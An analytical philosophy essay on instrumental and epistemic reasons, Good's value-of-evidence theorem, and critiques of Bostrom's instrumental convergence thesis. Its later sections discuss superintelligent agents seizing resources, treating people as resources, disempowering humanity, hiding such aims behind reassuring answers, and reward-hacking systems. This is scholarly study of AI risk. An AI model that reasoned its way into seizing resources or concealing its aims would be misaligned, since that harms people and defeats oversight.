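Thomas Kelly made this objection in 2003. He says he has no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed or whether Hubert Humphrey was an only child, and that true beliefs about these things would not serve any of his goals. But if he comes across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he has a strong reason to believe it, the same reason he would have if he had gone looking for the answer. In another of his cases, he wants not to know how a film ends because he hasn't seen it yet. If someone tells him anyway, he has reason to believe what he hears, even though believing it frustrates his goal.

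An instrumental reason normally doesn't apply to people who don't care about the goal. In Sharadin's example, a chess player who is told that she should castle to avoid checkmate can reply that she is sick of the game and would welcome losing. But Kelly can't dismiss the evidence about Russell by saying that he doesn't care which hand Russell used.

Instrumentalists could say that everyone wants to believe the truth about everything. In the film case, Kelly's desire for truth would then be weaker than his desire for suspense. But nothing competes with it in the Russell case, and Kelly still reports no such desire. We can't dismiss his report by arguing that the reason is universal and so everyone must have the desire, because that assumes instrumentalism can explain a universal reason, which is the point at issue. Saying that beliefs by their nature aim at truth doesn't help either. *Against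 Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* reports that Kelly compares this with saying that hearts aim to pump blood. He has a heart, but it doesn't follow that pumping blood is one of his aims.

In a second reply, Schroeder suggests that an error on any subject might spread to subjects that matter. Sharadin tests this by imagining that he wakes up wanting only coffee and believing, on no evidence, that it rained in Paris on Napoleon's twenty-second birthday. A few minutes later a colleague proves him wrong, and he drops the belief. He can't see how the error could have affected his beliefs about filters, money or which cafés were open.

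A defender could insist that there was a tiny chance of it, but then the reason to follow the evidence would be tiny too, and Kelly's evidence about Russell seemed to give him a strong reason. The defender might answer that the evidence strongly favours one answer over the other, while Kelly's goals determine how much it matters which he accepts. That seems right as far as it goes, but it implies that believing the opposite of what strong evidence shows is hardly a mistake when nothing depends on the belief.

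Some instrumentalists accept something close to this. Müller and Díaz (2025), in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, describe Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen's view that evidence by itself only permits a belief. An agent has a reason to form the belief if she also has practical reasons to find out the truth. Someone who wonders whether his lawn treatment harms the environment has such reasons. Michelle Dyke instead holds that a social group's aims give its members reasons even if they don't share those aims. Both replies may work for human beings, but the first relies on what an agent ought to care about, and the second wouldn't apply to a solitary sand-counter.

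In *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Willoughby defends the view that norms such as respecting one's evidence have force because they are useful. A norm can be useful even if following it on a particular occasion is not. Sorting the facts he will need from the ones he won't would take Kelly some effort, and he would sometimes guess wrong, so he may do better to believe whatever the evidence supports. This gives him a reason to have that habit, but it is less clear that it gives him a reason to believe that Russell was left-handed, just as a reason to keep a first-aid kit in the car is not a reason to put on a bandage.

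Sharadin is an instrumentalist, but he thinks other instrumentalists should concede that the reason to follow evidence isn't universal. People care about the truth on many questions, and false beliefs on many others could keep them from achieving their goals. The exceptions are so rare that we treat the reason as if everyone always had it, much as Europeans once thought all swans were white.

That explains our habits well, but the explanation depends on how many things people care about. An agent with one narrow goal might have no use for the truth on most questions. The sand-counter and the machine with the concrete share a reason to follow the evidence on whatever bears on their goals, but the relevant evidence may hardly overlap.

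### What people think about indifferent believers

Much of this debate depends on the intuition that Kelly ought to believe what the evidence shows. Müller and Díaz tested whether people without philosophical training share it. In one of their stories, Nancy has no desire to know the official drink of Delaware, but a friend she knows to be very reliable tells her that it is milk. Participants answered questions about Nancy's interests and evidence, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that she ought to believe what she had heard.

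In the first study, 109 of 189 participants rejected at least one of the story's stipulations, and 69 thought that the character did prefer a true belief to a false one. In the second study, 174 of 301 new participants rejected a stipulation. Most of those whose ratings counted had accepted that the character was indifferent and had good evidence for the claim, and they still tended to agree that she ought to believe it, with average ratings of about 5.5 and 5.6.

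The studies also compared explanations of this judgement. When Müller and Díaz considered them together, the only one that predicted it was that the character should prefer to believe in line with the information, whether or not she does. Müller and Díaz count this in favour of instrumentalists who appeal to the aims people ought to have. But an intrinsicalist would also expect people who think that Nancy ought to believe her friend to think that she ought to prefer believing him. The results do tell against the idea that people judge as they do because they expect the belief to be useful. In the first study, thinking that a lapse might lead the character to bad decisions or further false beliefs made no significant difference.

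### Why free evidence never hurts an expected utility maximiser

Kelly's cases are about what to believe once an agent has the evidence, but agents also have to decide whether to seek it. *An instrumentalist unification of zetetic and epistemic reasons* derives both reasons to inquire ("zetetic" reasons) and epistemic reasons from one principle about how reasons pass from ends to means. Expected utility theory gives a more exact result for inquiry.

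I. J. Good argued in 1967 that if an agent gives up nothing to get evidence, deciding after seeing it is never worse in expectation than deciding before. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces forerunners of the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

Write *p*(*s*) for the probability an agent gives to state *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) for the utility of doing *a* in that state, so that EU(*a*) is the sum of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) over the states. If she observes result *e*, she replaces *p*(*s*) with *p*(*s* | *e*), the probability of *s* given *e*. This is called conditionalising. Write EU(*a* | *e*) for the expected utility of *a* after she has done so. The proof goes like this:

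1. Let *a*\* be the best act on her present information. Deciding now is worth EU(*a*\*).
2. After seeing *e*, she will choose whichever act then has the highest expected utility. Call that highest figure *B*(*e*). Before she looks, deciding afterwards is worth the average of these figures, Σₑ *p*(*e*) × *B*(*e*).
3. Her present probability for each state is the average of the probabilities she would have after each result. So EU(*a*\*) is also an average, Σₑ *p*(*e*) × EU(*a*\* | *e*).
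4. After any result she can still do *a*\*, so EU(*a*\* | *e*) can't be greater than *B*(*e*).
5. So EU(*a*\*) ≤ Σₑ *p*(*e*) × *B*(*e*).

The proof holds whichever outcomes have high utility. In effect, an agent who looks at the evidence can always ignore it, and she changes her choice only when she then expects another option to be better.

For the cook with the doubtful egg, a large omelette is again worth 1, a small one .8 and a ruined one 0. If she is 70 per cent confident that the egg is fresh, then without more evidence she should leave it out and make the small omelette. But she could first drop the egg in a bowl of water. Suppose that 90 per cent of fresh eggs sink and 20 per cent of rotten ones do. The probability that this egg sinks is .7 × .9 + .3 × .2 = .69, and the probability that it is fresh if it sinks is .63 / .69, or about .913.

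| Result | Probability | Expected utility of cracking | Expected utility of leaving | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinks | .69 | .913 | .8 | Crack |
| Floats | .31 | .226 | .8 | Leave |

Testing first is worth .69 × .913 + .31 × .8, which is about .878. That is .078 more than deciding without the test.

Now suppose a saboteur is cooking, and he values each outcome at 1 minus the cook's figure. Without the test, he would crack the egg, hoping it was rotten, for an expected utility of .3. With the test, he would crack it only if it floated, which raises his expected utility to .378, so he also gains .078. When there are two acts to choose from, someone whose preferences are exactly reversed always gains the same amount from a test.

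### What the theorem leaves out

The two sides of the inequality can be equal. If 60 per cent of fresh eggs sank and 50 per cent of rotten ones did, seeing the egg sink would raise the cook's confidence only to about 74 per cent. She would leave the egg whatever she saw, so the test would be worth nothing to her. Likewise, if none of Kelly's choices depends on Russell's handedness, Good's theorem gives Kelly no reason to find out about it.

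The agent must also lose nothing by getting or having the evidence. If fetching the bowl lowers the cook's utility by more than .078, she shouldn't fetch it. Anything the agent dislikes about having the evidence counts as a loss, including knowing what it shows. Someone who wants a film to surprise him, for example, loses something when he hears the ending. The proof rules out such losses by giving *u*(*a*, *s*) the same value whether or not the agent has looked. So although it holds for any utility function of that form, it doesn't cover agents who care about staying ignorant.

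Looking for evidence mustn't change the facts either, as it could if a man made his wife angry by repeatedly asking whether she was. The agent must also expect to handle the result well. Someone who knows that a worrying medical test result would make her panic might reasonably decline the test, even if a calm person in her position should take it. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion clearly false if stated without restrictions. The proof above also assumes that the agent becomes certain of a result, but Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends it to evidence that only shifts her probabilities, such as a glimpse of the egg in cloudy water.

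The theorem is about choosing acts, so it has no direct implications for what anyone should believe. Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, builds on Good's proof to argue for conditionalising on all one's evidence. That takes a further argument, because the proof assumes that the agent will conditionalise on what she sees and shows that she can then expect to choose at least as well. The proof also gives her no practical reason to form accurate beliefs on matters that affect none of her choices.

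Even when the test is worth having, it can mislead. There is a 6 per cent chance that the egg is rotten but sinks, so that the cook adds it and ruins the omelette. Without the test, she would have left the egg out and had a small but edible omelette. Under expected utility theory, the gains from the test's other results can make up for this loss, but Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which they may not.

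### A cautious cook

On Buchak's risk-weighted theory, how much an outcome counts depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. A rational agent may give extra weight to the worst ones. For the cook, the risk-weighted expected utility of an option is

.8 × *r*(chance of at least a small omelette) + .2 × *r*(chance of a large one),

where *r* represents her attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. Suppose instead that she is cautious and *r*(*p*) = *p*². Leaving the egg is worth .8, since a small omelette is then certain. If she tests it and cracks it when it sinks, she has a .94 chance of at least a small omelette and a .63 chance of a large one. That comes to .8 × .884 + .2 × .397, or about .786, which is less than .8.

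So the cautious cook would rather not know whether the egg sinks. She can't expect to look and then leave the egg anyway, because if it sinks, cracking it will be worth *r*(.913), about .834, and she will prefer to crack it. In such cases, according to *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the possible gains from evidence that doesn't mislead.

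As Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak doesn't think ordinary expected utility maximisers are irrational. Good's theorem still applies to them. But if she is right that caution is also rational, some rational agents have no overall reason to accept free evidence that bears on their choice. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can even be epistemically commendable. A reader who finds that incredible could take it as an objection to Buchak.

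### Paying not to know

Dmitri Gallow describes an agent who would pay a great deal to avoid evidence. She maximises expected utility, but the result depends on how she works out the probabilities. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, writes the expected utility of an act as

EU(*a*) = Σ_w *p*ₐ(*w*) × *u*(*w*),

where *w* is a way the world might be and *p*ₐ gives the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she does *a*. Evidential decision theorists take *p*ₐ(*w*) to be the probability of *w* given that she does *a*, so an act can look better because it would be good news. For causal decision theorists, it is how likely *w* would be to result if she did *a*.

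In Pay for Ignorance, an agent called Sia wants only paperclips and values each one equally. She first chooses whether to give up 90 paperclips, and then whether to give up one. Yesterday a predictor who is never wrong studied her program. If he predicted that she would give up the single paperclip at the second stage, he awarded her 100 in advance. Before her second choice, he tells her what he predicted if she kept the 90, but not if she gave them up. Sia knows all this.

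Suppose Sia is an evidential decision theorist. If she doesn't know the prediction, paying the one paperclip is a sure sign that she has received the 100, and refusing is a sure sign that she hasn't. So she will pay and have 99, minus anything she paid earlier. If she knows the prediction, her choice gives her no further evidence about the award, and paying just loses her a paperclip. So she will refuse, and because the predictor will have foreseen this, she will get nothing.

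Whether Sia should give up paperclips to stay ignorant depends on how rational agents make a series of choices. A *sophisticated* chooser first works out what she will do later, then chooses what to do now given that. A sophisticated Sia expects to end up with nothing if she hears the prediction and with 99 − 90 = 9 paperclips if she doesn't. So she gives up 90 paperclips to avoid information she could have had for free.

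A *resolute* chooser picks the best overall plan at the start and keeps to it, even if following it later stops maximising expected utility. Resolute Sia keeps the 90 paperclips, hears the prediction, gives up the one paperclip anyway and ends up with 99. Sophisticated choice is the more orthodox view.

Good's proof fails for the sophisticated evidentialist at its third step, which averages over the possible results using the same probabilities whichever act she performs. But for Sia, the probability that the predictor expected her to pay is 1 given that she pays and 0 given that she doesn't. A causal decision theorist wouldn't pay the 90 paperclips here. Nothing she does today can change what the predictor did yesterday, so she would refuse to give up the single paperclip whether or not she knew the prediction. Gallow says he could make the same points about a causal decision theorist, though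 he would presumably need to change the story.

Sia's strange preference comes from her decision theory, not her goal. The example would work with almost anything she could collect and give away, and an agent with the same goal but a different decision theory would let the predictor speak.

Resolute choice would also help the cautious cook. She could plan to test the egg and leave it uncracked whatever the result. This plan is worth .8, the same as not testing, so the test would do her no harm. But if the egg sank, keeping to the plan would mean leaving it uncracked, although by then she would prefer to crack it.

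## Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives reason to seek resources

Evidence is of little use to an agent that can't act on it, and acting takes energy, materials and time, so resources look like another means to almost any goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources, and to protect and improve themselves. He called these tendencies "basic drives", meaning, as Bostrom quotes him, that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom shares the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive", which suggests an urge. He remarks that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though most have a good instrumental reason to do it.

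Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists five: survival, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. The last two are linked because technology determines what an agent can make from its resources.

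### Why a machine might want more than it needs

People usually want more than they need to stay alive. Bostrom grants that much of this comes from wanting status, mates and influence, which a machine without rivals or neighbours might not care about. So we might expect a superintelligent machine, one that reasons far better than any human, to settle for enough computing power to run its own mind.

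Bostrom thinks this expectation is unwarranted. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backup systems and defences. It could also get more matter and energy with very little effort. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself, so an agent could colonise much of the universe by successfully launching just one. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to find better ways of running the planet and to guard it more securely. The benefit of extra resources might shrink quickly, but if the effort needed to get them kept falling too, the agent might never have a reason to stop.

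Impatience wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from seeking more resources either. Suppose an agent gives anything that happens in 100 million years a millionth of the weight it would give the same thing today. The resources gained by a probe launched then would matter a millionth as much to the agent now, but so would the resources used to launch it. If the probe would be worth launching today, it would still be worth launching then.

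Bostrom says that people might be a threat to such an agent, and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". An agent that wanted to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as that produced the most digits, and destroy them as soon as it expected that to produce more. As Gallow reports, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the thesis to suggest that the "default outcome" of creating such a machine is existential catastrophe, though Bostrom hedges most of his claims and never sets out the argument in full.

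### Sharadin's reconstruction

Sharadin sets it out as follows:

1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to seek extreme amounts of physical resources if and only if seeking them promotes one of its goals.
2. Seeking them promotes nearly any goal that such an agent might have.
3. So nearly every superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to seek them, whatever it wants.

The argument is valid, and its first premise applies promotionalism, which Sharadin accepts. He also accepts that the reason in the conclusion would be dangerous, since an agent that took so much might leave people without what they need. He can therefore dispute only the second premise.

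Bostrom's premise looks plausible for electricity. An agent can use electricity for most projects, and it can sell any surplus to buy whatever it lacks. There is no obvious point at which this stops working. But we can't tell whether the premise is true without knowing what it means to promote a goal. Bostrom writes of increasing the chances that an agent will achieve its goal, which suggests a probabilistic account. Sharadin thinks a probabilist should accept the contrastive version.

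### Extreme rather than none, and extreme rather than moderate

On the contrastive account, the second premise is incomplete until we say what the agent would do instead. Brett had a reason to cook people rather than poison, but this was alarming only if he was likely to face that choice. We also need to know which options the superintelligent agent is likely to face.

If the alternative is to acquire no resources at all, the second premise is very plausible, since an agent with nothing can achieve very little. But the conclusion is then that almost every agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources *rather than none*. That is dangerous only when an agent has to choose between those two options, which should be rare. Sharadin suggests that we could make it rarer still by guaranteeing every agent, human or artificial, a basic income. His point is that a danger meant to arise in a wide range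 of situations shouldn't be so easy to remove, and he isn't recommending a basic income as a safety policy.

A reason to acquire extreme resources *rather than moderate ones* would be much more worrying, assuming people could live safely alongside an agent with moderate resources. But Sharadin thinks the second premise is false in this case. If he wants to buy a stick of gum right now, he is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. If he wants to be middle-class, the million would prevent it. The invented figures below show how differently goals can depend on resources.

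| Goal | Chance of success with no resources | With moderate resources | With extreme resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a stick of gum | 0 | .99 | .99 |
| Be middle-class | 0 | .90 | 0 |
| Cover a continent in concrete | 0 | 0 | .80 |

Extreme resources are better than none for the first and third goals. They are better than moderate resources only for the third.

A defender of Bostrom might doubt that the two chances of buying gum are exactly equal, since the price may have gone up, or the shop may be shut and its owner open to bribery. But Sharadin wants the gum right now, which leaves no time to acquire a million dollars first. In a similar example from Gallow, a machine wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources first would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

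In a footnote, Sharadin says that Elson's account of promotion also seems to undermine Bostrom's argument, because acquiring extreme resources will seldom be better than everything else an agent can do. But on Elson's definition an act has to be better than only one available alternative, which makes the second premise easy to satisfy and therefore uninformative, rather than false. Even the person who wants to be middle-class may have some reason to seek a vast fortune, since she might fail and end up middle-class, whereas giving away everything she owned would make her poor.

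### How many goals need extreme resources

Bostrom could reply that gum and middle-class life are unusual goals, and that most of the goals a superintelligent agent might have would need extreme resources. Sharadin answers that we have no reason to believe this, and that sampling possible goals at random doesn't support it. He adds that Bostrom can't use this reply, because Bostrom's argument was meant to work without any assumptions about what the agent wants.

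The second answer seems too quick. Someone who doesn't know which card is on top of a pack can still know that most of the cards aren't aces. Similarly, Bostrom could make a claim about most possible goals without knowing what a particular agent wants, but he lacks an argument for that claim.

The online discussion *instrumental convergence* considers only "compactly describable" goals. It calls a type of strategy convergent if the best policies for most of these goals are likely to be of that type. This avoids the difficulty about contrasts, because a best policy is at least as good as every alternative. But buying a stick of gum is as easy to describe as calculating the digits of pi, so we would still have to count the goals of each sort. The discussion also observes that two powerful chess engines are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak ones. This is evidence that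 capable agents with the same goal agree about the means to it, but Bostrom's argument requires agreement about means among agents with different goals.

### Whether a richer world fits the goal better

Sharadin next considers the account on which an act promotes a goal by making the world fit it better. If he already has a million dollars and gets one more, the world fits his goal of buying gum no better than before. Owning more doesn't by itself make the world fit the goal of counting sand better either, because that goal isn't about owning anything. He concludes that extreme resources improve the fit only when the goal involves having them. Bostrom can't assume that it does, since his argument was meant to make us fear agents with innocent goals.

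This objection is too strong, because it also implies that the sand-counter has no reason to walk to the beach, since she hasn't counted any grains when she gets there. Any account of promotion has to give some credit for steps that help later. A defender of fit could do this by including what happens afterwards in the worlds she compares. A world in which the sand-counter buys a fleet of counting machines might then fit her goal much better than one in which she counts by hand.

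Sharadin allows that resources could make a complete count more likely, but he replies that anyone who appeals to this is relying on probability again, and so needs a contrast. That seems right. On the expected-fit account he developed with Dellsén, we would have to compare the fleet of machines with whatever else she could do with her time, and for a small enough beach the fleet might not do better.

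### Goals that have no end

Bostrom's favourite examples, such as calculating the digits of pi, are very different from buying gum. An agent calculating pi could apparently always benefit from another computer. Sharadin calls such goals open-ended and considers whether they rescue the second premise.

His first response is that even if they did, the conclusion would cover only agents with open-ended goals. To extend it to superintelligent agents in general, Bostrom would have to show that most of them will have such goals. This is a fair limit on the argument, but it is less reassuring if we have some reason to expect open-ended goals in the machines people actually build. The worry would then depend on those machines' goals.

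Open-ended goals are also a problem for a purely probabilistic account of promotion. Pi has no last digit, so the chance of calculating all its digits is zero however many computers an agent has. On such an account nothing would promote the goal, so an agent who wanted all the digits would have no more reason to calculate a trillion than to calculate none. To make sense of Bostrom's example, we have to say that the agent gets more of what it wants with each digit, which expected utility theory and the expected-fit account both allow.

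### An agent that can't be sure it has finished

Bostrom's reply in *The Superintelligent Will* also covers modest goals. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips and has apparently made them. It can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it could use more resources to check and recheck.

Suppose an agent values success at 1 and failure at 0, and is 99 per cent sure it has succeeded. Each test has a 90 per cent chance of finding a fault if there is one, independently of the other tests, and the agent can correct any fault it finds. The tests then have the following values.

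| Test | Chance of a fault before the test | Gain from the test |
|---|---|---|
| First | .01 | .009 |
| Second | .001 | .0009 |
| Third | .0001 | .00009 |
| Fourth | .00001 | .000009 |

If testing has no drawback and the agent has nothing better to do, it will go on testing forever, because the gain is always above zero. If each test lowers its utility by .00001, it will stop after the third. Bostrom states explicitly that the agent will test endlessly only if testing has no relevant drawback and no alternative has a higher expected utility. Even a slight liking for something else, such as watching the rain, could be enough to make it stop.

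Free testing wouldn't always require more resources either. If the tests are independent, the agent can get as close to certainty as it likes by reusing the same gauge. More equipment would help only with errors that repetition can't reveal, such as a badly calibrated gauge. If the chance of that is one in a million, a second gauge is worth at most a millionth of the value of the paperclips, and the agent could buy one rather than take resources by force.

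The risks of acquisition depend on what the agent wants. Suppose it wants the 32 paperclips to keep existing, and there is a chance *r* that people will resist a seizure of resources and destroy the paperclips. A seizure that only removed the doubt about the gauge would then be worthwhile only if *r* was less than about one in a million. But if the agent only wants to *have made* 32 paperclips, it has almost nothing to lose, because it has almost certainly succeeded already and nobody can undo that by destroying the paperclips or the agent. Even a reckless attempt to seize a factory full of gauges could then be slightly better than doing nothing, though not better than using the catalogue.

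Bostrom is right that a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. But his example supports a narrower claim than the second premise, because it applies only to an agent that cares about one thing, loses nothing by making an effort and has no easier way to remove its last doubts. An agent that wanted its paperclips to last for ever would have more use for resources, since there would always be something new to protect them from.

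### Having a fortune and seeking one

Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he would probably fail. So something can be useful to have but irrational to seek. Gallow thinks Bostrom conflates usefulness with a reason to seek when he infers that agents are likely to pursue something from the fact that having it would help them.

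A simple calculation separates them. Let *b* be the benefit of having the resources, *p* the chance that an attempt to get them succeeds, *f* the loss if it fails, and *c* the cost of trying. If we measure everything against the best alternative, the attempt is worthwhile if and only if

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *f* − *c* > 0.

The usefulness of resources shows only that *b* is above zero. As Gallow points out, even birthday candles are worth having in this sense if an agent gives up nothing to get them, but we don't expect superintelligent machines to stockpile them.

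Some people reply to Gallow that getting resources will cost a superintelligent agent very little. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which we are supposed to know nothing about. His answer works for *c* and *f*, since an agent might hate the act of acquiring things. It works less well for *p*, because a more capable agent is more likely to succeed at what it tries to do, whatever it wants. The gap between having resources and seeking them should therefore narrow as agents become more capable.

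Sharadin uses the same distinction in his second response to open-ended goals. He would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Seeking extreme resources is harder than seeking moderate ones, and some ways of failing at it are more devastating. He concludes that even an agent that could always use more resources may do better by seeking a moderate amount.

Whether the agent would do better depends on how it values each further success. Suppose a machine can calculate 1 trillion digits of pi with the computers it has. If it tries to take over the world's computers, it has a chance *p* of calculating 1,000 trillion, but if it fails it will calculate none. If it values every digit equally, it should try as long as *p* is greater than one in a thousand. Suppose a second machine faces the same choice but values *n* trillion digits at *n*/(*n* + 1). A trillion digits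 are then worth a half, and no number of digits is worth as much as 1, so it should try only if *p* is greater than 0.5005. Both machines want more digits without limit. Sharadin's reply is convincing for the second machine, but the first would accept a 99 per cent chance of calculating nothing.

### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad similarly divides Bostrom's thesis into two claims and adds a third that he thinks any argument for catastrophe needs. *Goal Realization* is the claim that several things would make agents more likely to achieve their goals, for a wide range of goals and situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

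Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one, as Thorstad's bank robbery example showed. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Pursuit either. Most people want some money, but few would take a great deal at other people's expense, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more broadly that arguments like Bostrom's tend to assume an agent with one overriding goal, which evolved agents don't have. We eat without restraint when we are hungry, then remember that we want to lose weight when we are less hungry. The paper predicts that truly intelligent machines will be just as flexible. However, an agent with many goals may have more uses for resources than an agent with one. Thorstad doesn't rob the bank because some of his goals count against it,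 but a machine with a hundred goals might have none that do.

He considers an argument that many machines will be like that:

1. Humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned artificial agents.
2. There are things that misaligned agents would probably pursue to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.
3. So Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is true.

An agent is misaligned, roughly, if its goals or behaviour are unintended or undesirable from a human point of view. This definition makes the first premise easy to believe, but not the second. A machine that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it probably wouldn't overthrow humans. Thorstad suggests two stronger kinds of misalignment that would make the second premise more plausible. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent cares far too little about some ways of disempowering people. In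 *rapid swamping*, it values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the disempowerment of humanity.

A machine that values every digit of pi equally could illustrate swamping. Even if it cared enough about people to give up a quadrillion digits to avoid disempowering them, it would still disempower them if it expected to gain two quadrillion. A machine whose digits can never be worth more than 1 in total would not disempower people for more digits if it gave their disempowerment a disvalue greater than 1.

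Some of the evidence that training could produce such agents comes from small systems that learned the wrong behaviour. Researchers rewarded one for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks more sophisticated systems are less likely to make such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, which he says was far from the best language model, what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds.

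This is some evidence that such models can recognise when an instruction leaves out something important, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligent agent would want. If the orthogonality thesis is true, an agent could understand our moral objections perfectly and not care about them. Thorstad says that a system that wanted to disempower humanity wouldn't tell us so, and we would therefore expect a reassuring answer from a dangerous system too. But he doesn't need to prove that capable machines will be safe. He argues only that nobody has shown misalignment will be as severe as the second premise requires, and examples involving tomatoes and keys don't show it.

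### How weighty the dangerous reasons are

So far the question has mostly been whether reasons to seek extreme resources exist. In a companion paper, *How Strong Are The Instrumental Reasons to Destroy Humanity?* (2024), Sharadin considers how strong they are and argues that any dangerous convergent reasons are likely to be very weak, perhaps as weak as a reason can be.

The paperclip figures support his view for modest goals. If the weight of a reason depends on how much an act raises the chance of success, the reason to acquire a second gauge is a million times weaker than a reason to do something that would turn certain failure into certain success. The estimate is less secure for open-ended goals, because a machine that values all digits equally and could multiply its output by a thousand has a strong reason to do so if its chance of success is good.

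A weak reason can also be decisive when no other reason opposes it. The paperclip-maker would spend eternity on tests that each gained it almost nothing, because it had no better use for its time. Thorstad has a much stronger reason to rob a bank, but he doesn't do it because he cares about the people he would be robbing. We can't predict how an agent will behave from the strength of one reason alone.

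Sharadin thinks that even when the agents that worry Bostrom have a reason to acquire extreme resources, they will probably also have strong reasons to acquire moderate ones. He leaves open which reasons will outweigh the others. Expected utility theory could settle this if we can say something about the utilities of an agent whose goals we don't know.

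## What expected utility theory predicts when the goals are unknown

To predict what an expected utility maximiser will do, we need to know her utilities, but arguments for convergence are meant to work without that knowledge. One option is to treat her goals as random. We describe a decision, put a probability distribution over all the utility functions she could have, and calculate how likely each act is to have the highest expected utility.

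Gallow uses this method to test Bostrom's thesis. His agent is Sia again, but this time we know nothing about her desires. She might want to calculate pi, or to put the Nike symbol on the face of the moon. Gallow counts an act as convergent, in a weak sense, if the chance that she will choose it is greater than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of acts she can choose from. With ten acts, a 15 per cent chance would be enough.

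Gallow assigns probabilities to the desires Sia might have. He doesn't assign them to the decisions she might face, because he knows of no natural way to do so. Some of his results hold in every decision, but others hold only in the decision he describes.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

Gallow assigns utilities at random to worlds, the ways things might turn out. In a *small-world* decision, two acts could bring about the same world, so that world's description leaves out which act Sia chose. In a *grand-world* decision, each world could result from only one act, so Sia can care about what she does as well as what results from it.

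The difference between small and grand worlds matters in a case he calls Certain and Uncertain Acts. For every world, Sia has an act that is sure to bring it about. She also has an uncertain act that might bring about any of them. If the worlds are small, the expected utility of the uncertain act is an average of the worlds' utilities, which can't be higher than the highest of them. So no desires could make the uncertain act better than every certain one. If the worlds are grand, she might prefer the uncertain act to all the others because she enjoys not knowing what the future holds.

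Gallow thinks real decisions are grand. Suppose Sia is calculating pi and could pause to turn people into computers. We shouldn't assume she has no preference for carrying on with the calculation.

His first two propositions concern which desires are possible:

1. If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires would make one more rational, and infinitely many would make the other more rational.
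2. In a grand-world decision, for every act there are infinitely many desires that would make it better than all the alternatives.

An agent that wants only to die, for example, would take the first opportunity to kill itself. Neither proposition contradicts Bostrom, who claims only that agents are likely to want certain things.

### Two acts, then three

To say what is likely, Gallow needs a distribution. He calls Sia's desires *randomly sampled* if they meet these conditions:

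- We expect every world to satisfy her desires to the same degree, μ.
- A world is as likely to exceed μ by any given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes others.

His third proposition is that randomly sampled desires are exactly as likely to make act *a* more rational than act *b* as they are to make *b* more rational than *a*. This holds in every one-off decision, whether its worlds are small or grand.

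This is because any desires Sia could have can be reversed, as the saboteur reversed the cook's values. The reversed desires put each world as far below μ as the original desires put it above, and vice versa. An agent with the reversed desires prefers *b* whenever an agent with the original desires prefers *a*. Gallow's conditions make the two sets of desires equally probable, so Sia is as likely to prefer *a* as *b*. If the only two acts are seizing a power station and leaving it alone, Sia is as likely to do one as the other.

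The mirror doesn't show that three acts are equally likely to be best, because it turns the best act into the worst one. Gallow adds the assumption that the utility of each world has the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. If *p*ₐ(*w*) is the probability of world *w* given act *a*, then the standard deviation of the act's expected utility is

σ × √(Σ_w *p*ₐ(*w*)²).

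An act's expected utility varies most when the act leads to one world for certain. It varies less as the probability spreads over more worlds, because high and low utilities tend to cancel out. An act whose expected utility varies more is more likely to be Sia's best choice. So the fourth proposition is that, in a grand-world decision, an act is more likely to be her best choice the less it leaves to chance.

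Gallow's illustration has three acts with chances of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. The following acts would produce those figures.

| Act | Standard deviation of its expected utility | Chance that it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Leads to one world for certain | 1.00σ | 38% |
| Leads to either of two worlds, equally likely | 0.71σ | 33% |
| Leads to any of four worlds, equally likely | 0.50σ | 29% |

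The certain act is also the most likely to be worst, again with a 38 per cent chance, by the mirror argument. It is less often in the middle.

The fifth proposition sets a minimum. In a grand-world decision with *n* acts, Sia chooses any given act with a probability of at least

1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

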